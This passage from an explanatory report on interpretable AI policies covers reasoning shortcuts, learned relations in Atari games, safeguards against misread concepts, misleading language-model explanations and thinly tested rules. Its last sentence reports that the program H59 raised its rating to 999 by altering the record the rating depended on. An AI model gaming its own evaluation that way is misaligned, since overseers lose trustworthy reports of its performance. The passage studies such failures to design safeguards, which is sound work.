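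For example, suppose a network has to recognise handwritten digits, a fixed rule adds them, and the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The addition rule is correct and easy to read, and the training score is perfect despite the misread digits. But if the next sum is 4 + 2, the network reads it as 3 + 4, and the result is 7 instead of 6.

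The same problem can be dangerous. Suppose a self-driving car has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The car stops correctly even if its red-light concept also responds to pedestrians and its pedestrian concept never responds. If someone then adds the rule "in an emergency, go if there is no pedestrian", the car may drive at people. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not help, because it would rely on the same faulty concept.

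A reader could spot the mistake in the Pong shortcut because the opponent's paddle appeared in the tree. A reasoning shortcut is harder to spot because the rule uses the right concept, but the network that detects that concept is wrong.

When a game-playing agent learns a relation such as "left of", the meaning it learns may differ from the ordinary one. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained only to earn rewards often give such relations poor or uninterpretable meanings. Useful meanings also differ between games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" should apply only when the player is on the same platform as the ladder, while in Seaquest height does not matter. In Skiing, the learned relation covers a diagonal area above the flags, because the player has to steer early. A reader who took "left" literally would sometimes predict the wrong move.

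Their safeguard starts by having a language model supply a general definition of each relation. During training, the agent earns the game's reward but incurs a penalty if its version of a relation strays too far from that definition. If the penalty is too weak, the relation may no longer match its name, and if it is too strong, the relation cannot adapt to the game. In simplified versions of the three games, the agents matched or outperformed agents with hand-written relations. In the full games, the agents faced a trade-off between earning points and completing the broader goal.

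Marconato and colleagues compare other safeguards, including these:

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| People label the concepts in training examples | Teaches the intended meaning directly | Labels are expensive |
| The network must be able to redraw its input from the concepts | Prevents different things from sharing one concept | Allows consistent swaps, as in the digit example |
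| The network processes each object separately | Prevents confusion between objects | Requires a way to separate them |
| Several networks learn different possible meanings | Disagreement reveals doubtful concepts | Does not correct them |

The last method can reduce the work that the first requires, because people need to label only the concepts on which the networks disagree. Groups of five to ten networks were enough in practice.

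Many of the Atari policies avoid the problem by using fixed formulas to calculate concepts, such as the distance between two objects, from object positions. The meaning of these concepts cannot change during training, but their names may not fully describe what they represent. In the edited Seaquest program, a diver's horizontal position apparently also showed whether the submarine had picked up a diver. Such concepts are easy to check in games because a tester can place the objects at many known positions, record the concept's value at each and compare the results with the name. Shindo and colleagues mapped the values of "left" and "right" this way.

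### Explanations that come from general knowledge

People who do not want to read a program may ask a language model to explain it. As in the rebuilding test for readability, the model may fill gaps with its general knowledge of the game. For example, it may say that a Pong program follows the ball when the program follows the opponent's paddle.

An agent can learn a correct rule and give a plausible but wrong reason for it. EURISKO found that energy guns were a poor choice and concluded that a fleet should not have many weapons that are useless at one range. Lenat considered this good advice, but the guns' main weakness was that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Someone who relied on EURISKO's explanation might have bought energy guns again as soon as their range improved.

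One safeguard is to test the explanation in states where the usual reason and the program's real reason lead to different actions, as with the frozen opponent in Pong. Running the program in one such state is enough to refute the explanation, whereas thousands of ordinary states might not.

Another check is to replace names such as `ball` and `opponent` with neutral labels and ask the language model to explain the program again. If its account of what the program calculates changes, the first account probably came from the names. The games of Li and colleagues would suit a larger test because common sense gives the wrong answer in some of them. None of the game experiments above measured how often language models make this mistake or how many mistakes these checks would catch.

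### Short rules with little testing behind them

A short rule can seem more certain than it is because it leaves out the evidence behind it. An agent could write "Never combine these gems" after one failed attempt or after a thousand, and a reader couldn't tell which from the rule alone.

A printed rule may leave out much of the program it depends on. Qiu and colleagues print the move rule from a code policy for the number puzzle 2048. The rule takes about 20 lines. It moves up or left, whichever merges more tiles, and tries other directions only if neither is possible. Anyone who knows the game can follow it, but the complete program has 153 lines, and the rule depends on the rest to read the board. The program identifies each tile by the colour of a small patch at a fixed position on the screen. If the board moved or the colours changed, the rule would use the wrong numbers, even though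 its code would still look sound.

In its recorded game, the program scored 3,192 points, well above the target of 1,024. This shows that the program can succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often it does, because a program that fails half the time still has an even chance of passing a single trial.

The most direct safeguard is to show, next to each rule, how many games it has been tested in, in which versions, and how often it failed. It is unknown whether this would make readers more careful. The machine-learning practitioners who rated their trust in Pong programs had taken only a quick look at them, and nobody compared the ratings with the programs' reliability. The agent must also be unable to change these records, since H59 got its rating of 999 by changing the list of discoverers that the rating depended on.
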